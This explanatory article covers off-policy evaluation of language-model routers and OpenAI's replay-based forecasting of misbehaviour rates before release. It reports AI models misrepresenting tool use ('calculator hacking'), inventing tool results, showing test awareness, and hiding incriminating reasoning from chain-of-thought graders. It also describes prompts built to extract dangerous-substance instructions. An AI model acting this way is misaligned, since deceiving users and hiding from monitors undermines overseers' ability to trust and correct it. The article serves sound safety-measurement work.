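OpenAI could give its anti-scheming tests to both versions of a model, but a conversation with a real user happens only once, under the policy in force at the time. A policy is any rule that decides what a user gets, such as a router that picks a model for each prompt. Off-policy evaluation uses the old policy's logs to estimate how a new one would have done. It works well when the old policy chose among a few options partly at random and the company recorded the probability of each choice, but badly when the options are whole texts or when users picked the option for reasons that nobody recorded.

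### Origins in search advertising

The method developed in online advertising and recommendation, where companies log millions of automatic choices a day. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) describes its use at Microsoft's search engine Bing. An advert needed a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results. Testing a new reserve on live users took about two months, and the engineers had many to consider.

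They ran one experiment instead. For each results page, Bing multiplied its reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. After five weeks and 22 million pages, the researchers could estimate the effect of a different reserve by giving more weight to the pages whose random multipliers would be more likely under it. They checked this method by running a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomness slightly raised the number of adverts above the results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. Engineers could use the same data to answer questions they had not yet thought of, such as whether reserves should differ between types of search. The confidence intervals widened sharply for reserves outside the range tested.

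A router for language models poses the same problem. The router in *OrcaRouter* (2026) receives a single reward, combining quality, cost and penalties, for the model it picks, and no information about what the other models would have earned. This setting is called a contextual bandit. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) simulates it with benchmark data in which every model has answered every question, hiding all the scores except the chosen model's.

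### Weighting the logs

Let p_old(a | x) be the probability that the old policy picks option a for prompt x, p_new(a | x) the same for the new policy, and r(x, a) the reward, for example 1 if the user's problem was solved and 0 if not. The value of the new policy is its average reward:

V = E[Σₐ p_new(a | x) × r(x, a)]

Multiplying and dividing each term by p_old(a | x) changes nothing:

V = E[Σₐ p_old(a | x) × (p_new(a | x) / p_old(a | x)) × r(x, a)]

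This is now an average over choices made by the old policy, and the logs are a sample of those choices. The developer can therefore estimate V from n logged prompts as

(1/n) × Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = p_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

This is the inverse-propensity estimator. The propensity is the probability that the old policy would make the choice it made.

Suppose the old policy randomly sends 90% of prompts to a cheap model and 10% to a strong one, and the new policy would split them evenly.

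| Model | Logged prompts | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 900 | 630 (70%) | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 350 |
| Strong | 100 | 80 (80%) | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 710 | | 750 |

The old policy succeeded 71% of the time. The new policy's estimated success rate is 75%, which is halfway between the two models' rates, as expected.

The strong model's 100 prompts now carry half the total weight, so the estimate is less precise than a log of 1,000 suggests. The effective sample size measures the loss:

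(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.31 + 100 × 25) ≈ 360

Running the new policy on about 360 prompts would give roughly the same precision. The formula for effective sample size uses only the weights, so the developer can calculate it before looking at any outcomes. For a policy that always used the strong model, the effective sample size would be 100. If the old policy had sent the strong model only 1% of prompts, the developer would need 100,000 logged prompts to get an effective sample size of 1,000.

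### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

The plain estimator is sensitive to chance in how prompts are assigned. If the strong model had happened to receive 110 prompts instead of 100, with the same success rates, the estimate would have been 78.6%. The weights would then add up to 1,044. The self-normalised estimator divides by that sum instead of by 1,000, which gives 75.3%. In the example it cuts the standard error from 4.0 to 2.2 percentage points, but it introduces a slight bias in small samples.

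Self-normalising can also hide a gap in the data. If the old policy had never used the strong model, the plain estimator would give 35%, because half of the new policy's choices would count as failures. The self-normalised one would give 70%, because those choices would count as doing as well as the cheap model's. Neither figure contains any information about the strong model. The weights would show the gap, because they would average 0.5 when they should average about 1. Bottou and colleagues keep such gaps visible by setting extreme weights to zero and widening the interval to cover every reward the missing part could have earned, which here would give a range from 35% to 85%.

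The doubly robust estimator adds a prediction q(x, a) of the reward for each option:

(1/n) × Σ [Σₐ p_new(a | xᵢ) q(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ(rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

Suppose the developer predicts a 70% success rate for the cheap model and 90% for the strong one, which gives 80% for the even split. The strong model's logged results fall 10 points short of the prediction on 100 prompts with a weight of 5 each, so the second term subtracts 5 points and the estimate is again 75%. If the predictions had been right, the errors would have averaged zero and wrong weights would not have biased the estimate. The estimator is therefore accurate if either the predictions or the probabilities are accurate. Prediction-powered inference, which corrects an AI grader with a few human labels, uses the same formula with every weight equal to 1.

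### What the logs must contain

The old policy must have had some chance of choosing every option the new policy might choose, a condition called overlap. The company must also know those chances, and the log must include every confounder. To see why the recorded chances matter, suppose a router sends 10% of 1,000 easy prompts and 80% of 1,000 hard prompts to the strong model.

| Model | Successes, easy prompts | Successes, hard prompts | Raw success rate | Weighted estimate if it answered everything |
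|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 810 of 900 | 100 of 200 | 82.7% | 70% |
| Strong | 95 of 100 | 560 of 800 | 72.8% | 82.5% |

The strong model is better on both kinds of prompt but looks 10 points worse overall. Dividing each success by the probability recorded for its prompt corrects this: (95 / 0.1 + 560 / 0.8) / 2,000 = 82.5%. If the company had recorded only that the strong model got 45% of all prompts, the calculation would use 0.45 throughout and give the misleading 72.8%. Unrecorded overrides by staff cause a similar error, because the recorded probabilities are then wrong for the prompts that staff tend to override.

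Many routers always pick the option with the highest predicted score, which leaves no overlap. A company can restore it by routing a small share of prompts at random and storing the probability of each choice. If it has done neither but switched some regions to the new policy on a known date, it can fall back on difference-in-differences, as studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban did.

Even perfect logs show only how users behaved under the old policy. Bottou and colleagues asked what would have happened if users and advertisers had not reacted to the change. People who get better answers may start asking harder questions, and only a live test can show whether they do.

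### Why weighting whole replies fails

A language model is a policy whose action is an entire reply. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments the model writes one at a time. If the new model is 1.05 times as likely as the old one to write each token of a 200-token reply, the reply's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it is 0.95 times as likely, the weight is about 1/29,000. With weights this uneven, a few replies determine almost the whole estimate.

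As a rough calculation, suppose the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's and the logging policy's token probabilities varies independently from token to token with standard deviation s. The effective sample size for 200-token replies is then about e^(−200s²) times the number of logged replies, so it shrinks exponentially as s² grows.

| Typical difference per token (s) | What 10,000 logged replies are worth |
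|---|---|
| 5% | 6,100 |
| 10% | 1,350 |
| 20% | 3 |

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots. The logs came from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The new policies were the same model run again, a larger Llama model, the original with a different system prompt, and a version told to be unhelpful. For the policies that differed from the original, the effective sample size could fall below 1% of the log. For the identical model it should have been 100% but was 26%, because the researchers had to recompute the probabilities afterwards and the results did not match the probabilities from when the model wrote the replies.

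They then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%. Yet the estimates put pairs of policies in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Only 19% to 49% of the logged replies were of a kind that the changed policies would typically write, and smoothing can't supply the missing replies. A low effective sample size is therefore a useful warning, but a high one is weak evidence that the estimates are reliable if someone has altered the weights. Grading new replies written by each policy, much as OpenAI does when it replays past conversations with a new model, gave the right order 94% of the time. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 determined the right order, so the test shows agreement with a stronger AI grader, not with users.

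### Replacing exact texts with something coarser

The Bing researchers had already faced a mild form of this problem. Many different reserves would have put the same adverts on a page, and users react to the adverts they see, whatever the reserve. The researchers therefore weighted by the probability of the adverts shown instead of the probability of the exact reserve, which considerably widened the range of reserves for which the estimates were usable.

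Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, apply a similar idea to text. They sort replies into a small number of learned categories, such as styles, and choose a category for each prompt. If the old model wrote concisely 20% of the time and the new policy would do so half the time, the weights are only 2.5 for concise replies and 0.625 for the rest, and 10,000 replies have an effective sample size of 6,400. To follow the new policy, their system draws replies from the old model until one falls in the chosen category, which would take five draws on average for the concise style. Because the old model still writes the text, the estimated value of a category also applies under the new policy. It would not apply to a different model, whose concise replies might be better or worse.

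Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, evaluate a new model when they have human ratings for the old model's replies but only AI grades for the new one's. They convert each prompt and reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then weight the old replies to resemble the new ones as closely as possible. They use the AI grader's weighted errors on the old replies to correct its average grade on the new ones. In a test that estimated how often people preferred GPT-4 to other chatbots, their method's average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the doubly robust estimator and 41 for inverse-propensity weighting. Both alternatives used estimated weights because the models' probabilities were unavailable. On a second benchmark, the method's advantage was smaller and varied more from run to run.

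The weak point is the assumption that the grader makes similar mistakes on replies with similar meanings. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" may be close by this measure, yet the grader may judge one correctly and the other wrongly. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, raise the same objection to ready-made measures of meaning. They study agents that take many steps, such as shopping on a website, for which the likelihood ratios spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. They train a simulator on the logs to predict how the website would respond to each action, then let the new agent act inside it.

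Across six comparisons, the simulator's ranking of agents had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking, compared with −0.61 for inverse-propensity weighting. But each comparison involved only five or ten agents, and most of these were versions of one agent with increasing amounts of random behaviour mixed in. Guessing that more randomness is worse would probably have ranked them well too. For one task, the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The correlation also measures only how well the order matches, so the simulator's estimate of how often an agent succeeds could still be far off.

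### A health coach with seven users

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied these estimators to a small deployed system. Seven students uploaded data from their wearable devices and talked to an AI health coach in 23 sessions. The log had 350 turns, 280 of them rated from one to five stars. The researchers treated each turn as two choices instead of weighting the whole reply. The choices were which tool to use (none, web search, running code or email) and whether to reply concisely or in detail, which gives eight possible actions.

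They then estimated the value of four policies. The combined score weights ratings, tool success and an engagement measure according to the user's health literacy.

| Policy | Tools and engagement (self-normalised) | Satisfaction (doubly robust) | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
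| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool had the highest combined score, although it did worse than never using one on both separate measures. This can happen because the measures have different scales and the combined score weights their parts differently, so the ranking depends on the weighting. The intervals also overlap, and the one for always using a tool barely excludes zero.

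The system had not recorded its probabilities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them by training classifiers to predict which action the coach took. The style classifier's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 5 percentage points on average, and the tool classifier's by about 16. A 16-point error can greatly distort the weight when the probability is small. If the classifier gives a tool a 20% chance, the weight for a policy that always uses it is 5, but the correct weight would be 2.8 if the true chance were 36% and 25 if it were 4%.

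The researchers capped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of turns. That rules out a few enormous weights, but the effective sample could still be small, and they don't report its size. After the fifteenth turn of a conversation, the coach used a tool only 26% of the time. When the researchers estimate the effect of always using one, about three-quarters of those late turns therefore get a weight of zero, and the rest get weights of around 4, far below the cap.

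Users did not rate turns at random. A model that predicted which turns they would rate ranked a rated turn above an unrated one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To adjust for this, the doubly robust estimate gives more weight to rated turns of a kind that users seldom rated, but this helps only as far as the recorded features explain who rates what. Adjusting for tool use has the same limit. Replies that used a tool averaged 4.02 stars and the others 4.38, but users may have needed tools for harder questions.

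Ozolcer and Bae stress that averages can hide harm to particular groups. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. But the study divided seven people into four groups, an average of fewer than two per group, so this result may come from one student. The researchers acknowledge that their sample is too small and narrow to generalise from, but the result is a reason to look for the effect in a larger study.

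They also limit their claim to single turns. Weighting whole sessions would bring back the problem with long texts, because a ratio of 2 at each of 15 turns multiplies to about 33,000. A policy that always runs code would also slow the coach down, and the logs can't show how users would behave ten turns later. Ozolcer and Bae consider the procedure stable enough to guide the choice of policies without new trials, but its diagnostics only support using the logs to decide which policies to test on real users. Recording the true probabilities in the next version, and choosing tools at random on a small share of turns, would remove the largest source of doubt with little downside.

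### Logs in which users chose the model

Many products let people pick a model from a menu, so no router assigns models with probabilities that could be logged. Suppose half of the users are enthusiasts, who like 90% of replies from any model and choose the newest model 80% of the time. The other half are sceptics, who like 50% of replies from any model and choose the newest one 20% of the time. Satisfaction in the log will be 82% for the newest model and 58% for the older one, although the two are equally good. If the log doesn't identify the enthusiasts, reweighting can't remove this 24-point gap.

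Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small randomised experiment, combined with replaying the models on stored prompts, is enough to recover the true value of each model. In the experiment, chance picks the model, so enthusiasts and sceptics are equally likely to see any given reply. The average rating of reply m to prompt x in the experiment, r*(x, m), is therefore a fair score for that reply. Replaying model a on the stored prompts gives the replies it would have written, and the model's value is

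V(a) = the average over prompts x of E[r*(x, m)], with m drawn from model a's replies to x

The log of users' own choices is useful for estimating r*, although it does not appear in the formula. A few hundred ratings are too few to learn what people like in a reply, but a method can learn the general pattern from the large log and use the experiment to correct the log's bias.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on 20 models' summaries of 48 news articles, which an AI model graded. The summaries were real, but the researchers simulated the users' choices and the experiment. The table gives each method's average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, from using the model it recommends for an article instead of the best one, with 2,000 logged choices.

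| Data used | 20 randomised ratings | 200 randomised ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Both, pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |

The log helped when the experiment had only 20 ratings but was unnecessary when the experiment had 200. The log alone did as well as the pooled data, so the simulated confounding evidently did little harm to these recommendations, and this result is weak evidence about logs with severe confounding. When the researchers changed the scoring to give much credit only to nearly perfect summaries, the experiment alone did best, with an average loss of 0.038 across four combinations of sample sizes, compared with 0.048 for the log alone.

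Doubly robust correction did not always help either. When the researchers estimated each model's overall value, it lowered the log-only method's average error from 0.048 to 0.039 but raised the experiment-only method's from 0.084 to 0.161. The correction relies on the few randomised ratings each model received, so the noise it adds can outweigh the bias it removes.

The proof assumes that a rating depends on the model only through the reply. A user who can see the model's name may also rate its reputation, so the experiment should hide the name. The proof also requires that a model's reply depend only on the stored prompt and the model's own randomness. That holds for a single summary but not for a longer conversation, where the user's hidden traits also affect each new message. Jin and Syrgkanis leave such conversations to future work.

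## OpenAI's replay of past conversations before release

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Logs from the old model contain real conversations with users, but the old model wrote the replies, and reweighting them to estimate the new model's behavior fails for whole texts. OpenAI avoids reweighting by having the new model write its own replies to the logged conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called Deployment Simulation, and compares its forecasts with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4, 15 of 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate. On the main preregistered test, however, the forecasts did no better than assuming the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

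### What the replay estimates

OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, then grades the replies for each known kind, and the share it flags is the forecast of that kind's rate after release. OpenAI later repeats the grading on real conversations with the released model and compares the rates.

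The notation r(X → Y) means the rate of some misbehaviour when model X replies to conversations that users had with model Y. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was r(5.4 → 5.2), because GPT-5.2 was its predecessor. It is a counterfactual estimate of how often GPT-5.4 would have misbehaved if it had written one reply in each of the conversations people were having with GPT-5.2. The replay holds fixed the users, their requests and the old model's earlier replies, but a real release can change all three.

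Suppose a new model misreports its results in 2% of data-analysis requests and 0.1% of all others. If 5% of requests to the old model involve data analysis, the replay gives a rate of 0.195%. If users then bring more analysis to the new model because it is better at it, and the share rises to 15%, the actual rate will be 0.385%. That is almost twice the forecast, even though the replay measured the rate for each type of request correctly.

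Replaying a single reply also leaves out anything that builds up over a conversation, such as a chatbot's gradual reinforcement of a delusion. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases in the GPT-5 series. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI left out Enterprise accounts, temporary chats, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts do not cover those uses. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 concern content such as harassment and nine concern misaligned behaviour such as inventing the results of a tool.

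### Outcome-blinded forecasts

OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. After the release it made the replay more realistic, and it registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. Williams and colleagues therefore call the forecasts outcome-blinded, meaning the researchers could not have adjusted them to fit the results, although GPT-5.4 was already in use when they finished them.

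One method the researchers compared with replay was OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. To turn its scores into rates, they fitted a line for each category to the scores and observed rates of three earlier models. Three points are few for fitting a line, so this was not a strong baseline.

| Registered hypothesis | Final result for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
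| The simulation beats the assumption that GPT-5.2's rates will continue | Not supported: better in 11 of 20 categories but worse on average (P = 0.66) |
| The simulation beats the adversarial prompts | Better in 6 of 9 categories and on average (P = 0.047) |
| No new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies | The audit found none |

While analysing the results, the researchers found and corrected a mistake that had made the adversarial prompts' forecasts worse than they should have been. The correction raised the P-value from 0.006 to 0.047. Because they made it after seeing the results, they do not treat the final figure as confirmation. They also corrected a copying error in one of GPT-5.2's rates that had favoured the simulation in the comparison with no change.

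The tests score a forecast by how probable it makes the observed count. If the forecast rate is p and the graders flag K of N replies, the score is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

and lower is better. Common misbehaviours dominate the average of these scores. The simulation did worst on fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 cases per 100,000 replies and OpenAI observed 322. GPT-5.2's rate of 268 would have been a better guess. It did best on lying about tools, forecasting 198 when OpenAI observed 207 and GPT-5.2's rate was only 65. Leaving out fabricated facts would have turned the average in the simulation's favour, while leaving out lying about tools would have made the simulation look much worse. A test that depends on so few categories has little power.

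OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5-fold for both the simulation and the assumption of no change, so the simulation shows no advantage in typical error either.

The hypothesis about new misbehaviour relies on OpenAI's assumption that the audit would detect any new behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample. A behaviour that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times among 700,000, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The evidence that the audit can detect new behaviours comes from a single case, calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator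 but presents this as a web search. GPT-5.1 introduced this behaviour, and the audit would have found it before release.

### The direction of large changes

In the most quoted result, the simulation predicted the direction of large changes 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the adversarial prompts. A large change is a rise or fall by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, pooled across three releases and for disallowed content only. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the percentages without these counts.

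The simulation alone was right in five of the 13 cases, and the adversarial prompts alone were right in none. If the methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases concern extremist content, where no model failed any of the adversarial prompts, so the prompts could not show a change. The researchers counted these ties as wrong answers. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the adversarial prompts seven. Being unable to show a change is a real weakness of the adversarial prompts, but it is different from predicting a change in the wrong direction.

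Looking only at categories with large changes also favours the simulation over the assumption of no change, because that assumption is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold in those categories. The simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories that changed a lot, and in 3 of the other 9. Before release, a developer has only the forecasts to indicate which categories will change. The GPT-5.4 forecasts implied eight large changes from GPT-5.2's observed rates, and five went in the predicted direction. The other three, harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, rose when the forecasts implied a fall.

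### Why the largest forecast missed

For calculator hacking, OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and then observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which became possible only after release. The ratio of the forecast to the observed rate then splits into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

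The left bracket compares replayed and real replies by one model in the same kind of conversation, so it measures flaws in the replay environment, such as a tool that responds differently. The right bracket compares one model's replies in old and new conversations, so it measures the effect of changes in what users ask. These two errors can partly cancel. If the environment halves the rate of misbehaviour and the old conversations produce it 1.5 times as often as the new ones, the forecast is three-quarters of the true rate.

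Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must have caused at least an eightfold error for calculator hacking. OpenAI suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from what it uses to serve ChatGPT's users. It has since fixed this.

Changes in conversations had only a modest effect, which is reassuring about how users adapt, but the result covers only steps from one GPT-5 model to the next. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with substantially new abilities. They also suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, because rates often varied more while one model was in use than between successive models. However, changes to the system prompt during those weeks confound this comparison.

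### Test awareness, tools and public data

A replayed conversation begins with a real request, so it gives a model few clues that it is in a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary tests. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.08% of replays and 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% to 76% of transcripts from tests for scheming and reward hacking. However, ordinary conversations seldom contain the temptations that scheming tests are designed to provide. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations, whereas a newer model would see earlier replies it did not write and might take the difference in style as a sign of a test.

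Coding agents are harder to replay because they edit files and call other programs. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to anticipate. The researchers therefore used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, was given a real and a simulated continuation and had to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to chance.

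The judge and the imitator are the same model, so the judge may miss the imitator's mistakes. A difference that affects one session in a thousand would also barely change the percentage. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions was a more direct check, and it gave misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones.

Outside auditors have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so the researchers tested a public substitute. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors had received free access to ChatGPT. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data. The replay correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of the error is unavoidable with a sample of this size. A behaviour that occurs five times per 100,000 replies would produce about five flags, but the count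 could easily be two or nine by chance.

### Later forecasts and their checks

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, released with the model in April 2026, included forecasts from this method and warned that it was experimental and sometimes had significant biases. OpenAI could not fairly check those forecasts later because it had changed the replay software too much for the rates to be comparable. This is a serious gap, since the method's main attraction is that anyone with the logs can check its forecasts.

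For the next release, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compared two simulations, replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so any bias that affects both models in the same proportion cancels. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. No other change was significant at the 10% level. OpenAI did not correct for multiple tests, so either of these two changes could be a false positive. Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median error of 1.2-fold.

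In September 2026, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. Graders flagged serious misbehaviour about 53% less often than for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the graders rely partly on the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* calls fewer visible incidents together with better hiding "exactly the scary combination". If, for example, the graders caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, a 53% fall in flags would mean a true fall of about 30%.

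OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release, so checking forecasts against the rates measured after release does not reveal misbehaviour that the graders overlook. That misbehaviour is missing from both rates, and the forecast still looks accurate.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a related method used by the bank Nubank, which tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before release and bases the final decision on live evaluation. This does not replicate OpenAI's study, since a replication would require another developer with large logs of its own.

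### Failures too rare to appear

A replay can count only the failures that occur in the sample. If a failure has probability p per reply, n independent replies contain none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p after a test with no failures is the value that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a million replies, p is about 3 in a million. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026), so a million replies without a failure would be compatible with 7,500 failures a day.

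| True failure rate | Chance of seeing one in 100,000 replies | In 1 million | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% | 30 million |

Estimating a failure rate takes more data than seeing one failure. With K failures, the standard error is about 1/√K of the estimate, so with ten failures it is still about 30%. An 80% chance of detecting that a new model had doubled a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would require about 2.4 million replies from each model. OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

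Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a remedy. The developer divides conversations into groups, replays a larger share of the risky ones, and then weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of real traffic, much as off-policy estimators weight logged choices. Suppose risky conversations make up 1% of traffic and fail once in 10,000 replies, while the others fail once in 100 million. The overall rate is about 1 in a million, so a uniform sample of a million replies would contain about one failure. Replaying 500,000 conversations of each kind would produce about 50 failures among the risky ones, and the estimate of their contribution to the overall rate would have a relative standard error of about 14%.

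The 500,000 ordinary conversations would probably contain no failures. By the rule of three, that would only give an upper bound of 6 in a million on their failure rate, which is six times the true overall rate. Stratified sampling precisely estimates the rate of failures that the developer knows where to look for, but leaves the rate of other failures about as uncertain as before. The choice of groups therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes a tool called LASER that uses classifiers and reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating.

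### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

A model that refuses a harmful request in every short test may still comply once in a thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, used these small probabilities to forecast the worst prompt in a large deployment. For each test prompt they estimated the probability p of the harmful output and converted it to a score that rises with p:

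ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores follow a straight line:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest scores and extended the line. Suppose, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a p of at least 1.1% (ψ = −1.5), and the top 0.1% at least 6.6% (ψ = −1). Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then raises the highest score by about 0.5. The worst of 100,000 prompts should score about 0, so it would succeed about 37% of the time.

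They tested the method mainly on prompts that another model had written to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the prompts. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is.

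The method has not been tested at anywhere near the scale of a real deployment. Jones and colleagues extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 prompts to a day's ChatGPT traffic would take more than six. The line is also fitted to only ten scores, so the forecast depends on which prompts are in the test. The method also assumes that the test and the deployment draw on the same kind of prompts, but attackers change theirs when they fail.

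Another approach makes the failures more common. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mixed a small open model, Qwen 3 4B, with a less safe variant of it. They measured the failure rate in mixtures where failures were frequent, then extrapolated to the original model. This took a thirtieth of the replies that plain sampling would need.

A commenter on the post described how the method could fail if the original model's rare insults mostly use one word and the less safe variant's mostly use another. Mixing in the variant would make only its own word more common, so the extrapolation would miss most of the original's insults. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem with reweighting replies from an altered model, which was the more accurate method when failures took a single form but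 was sometimes far off when they took several.
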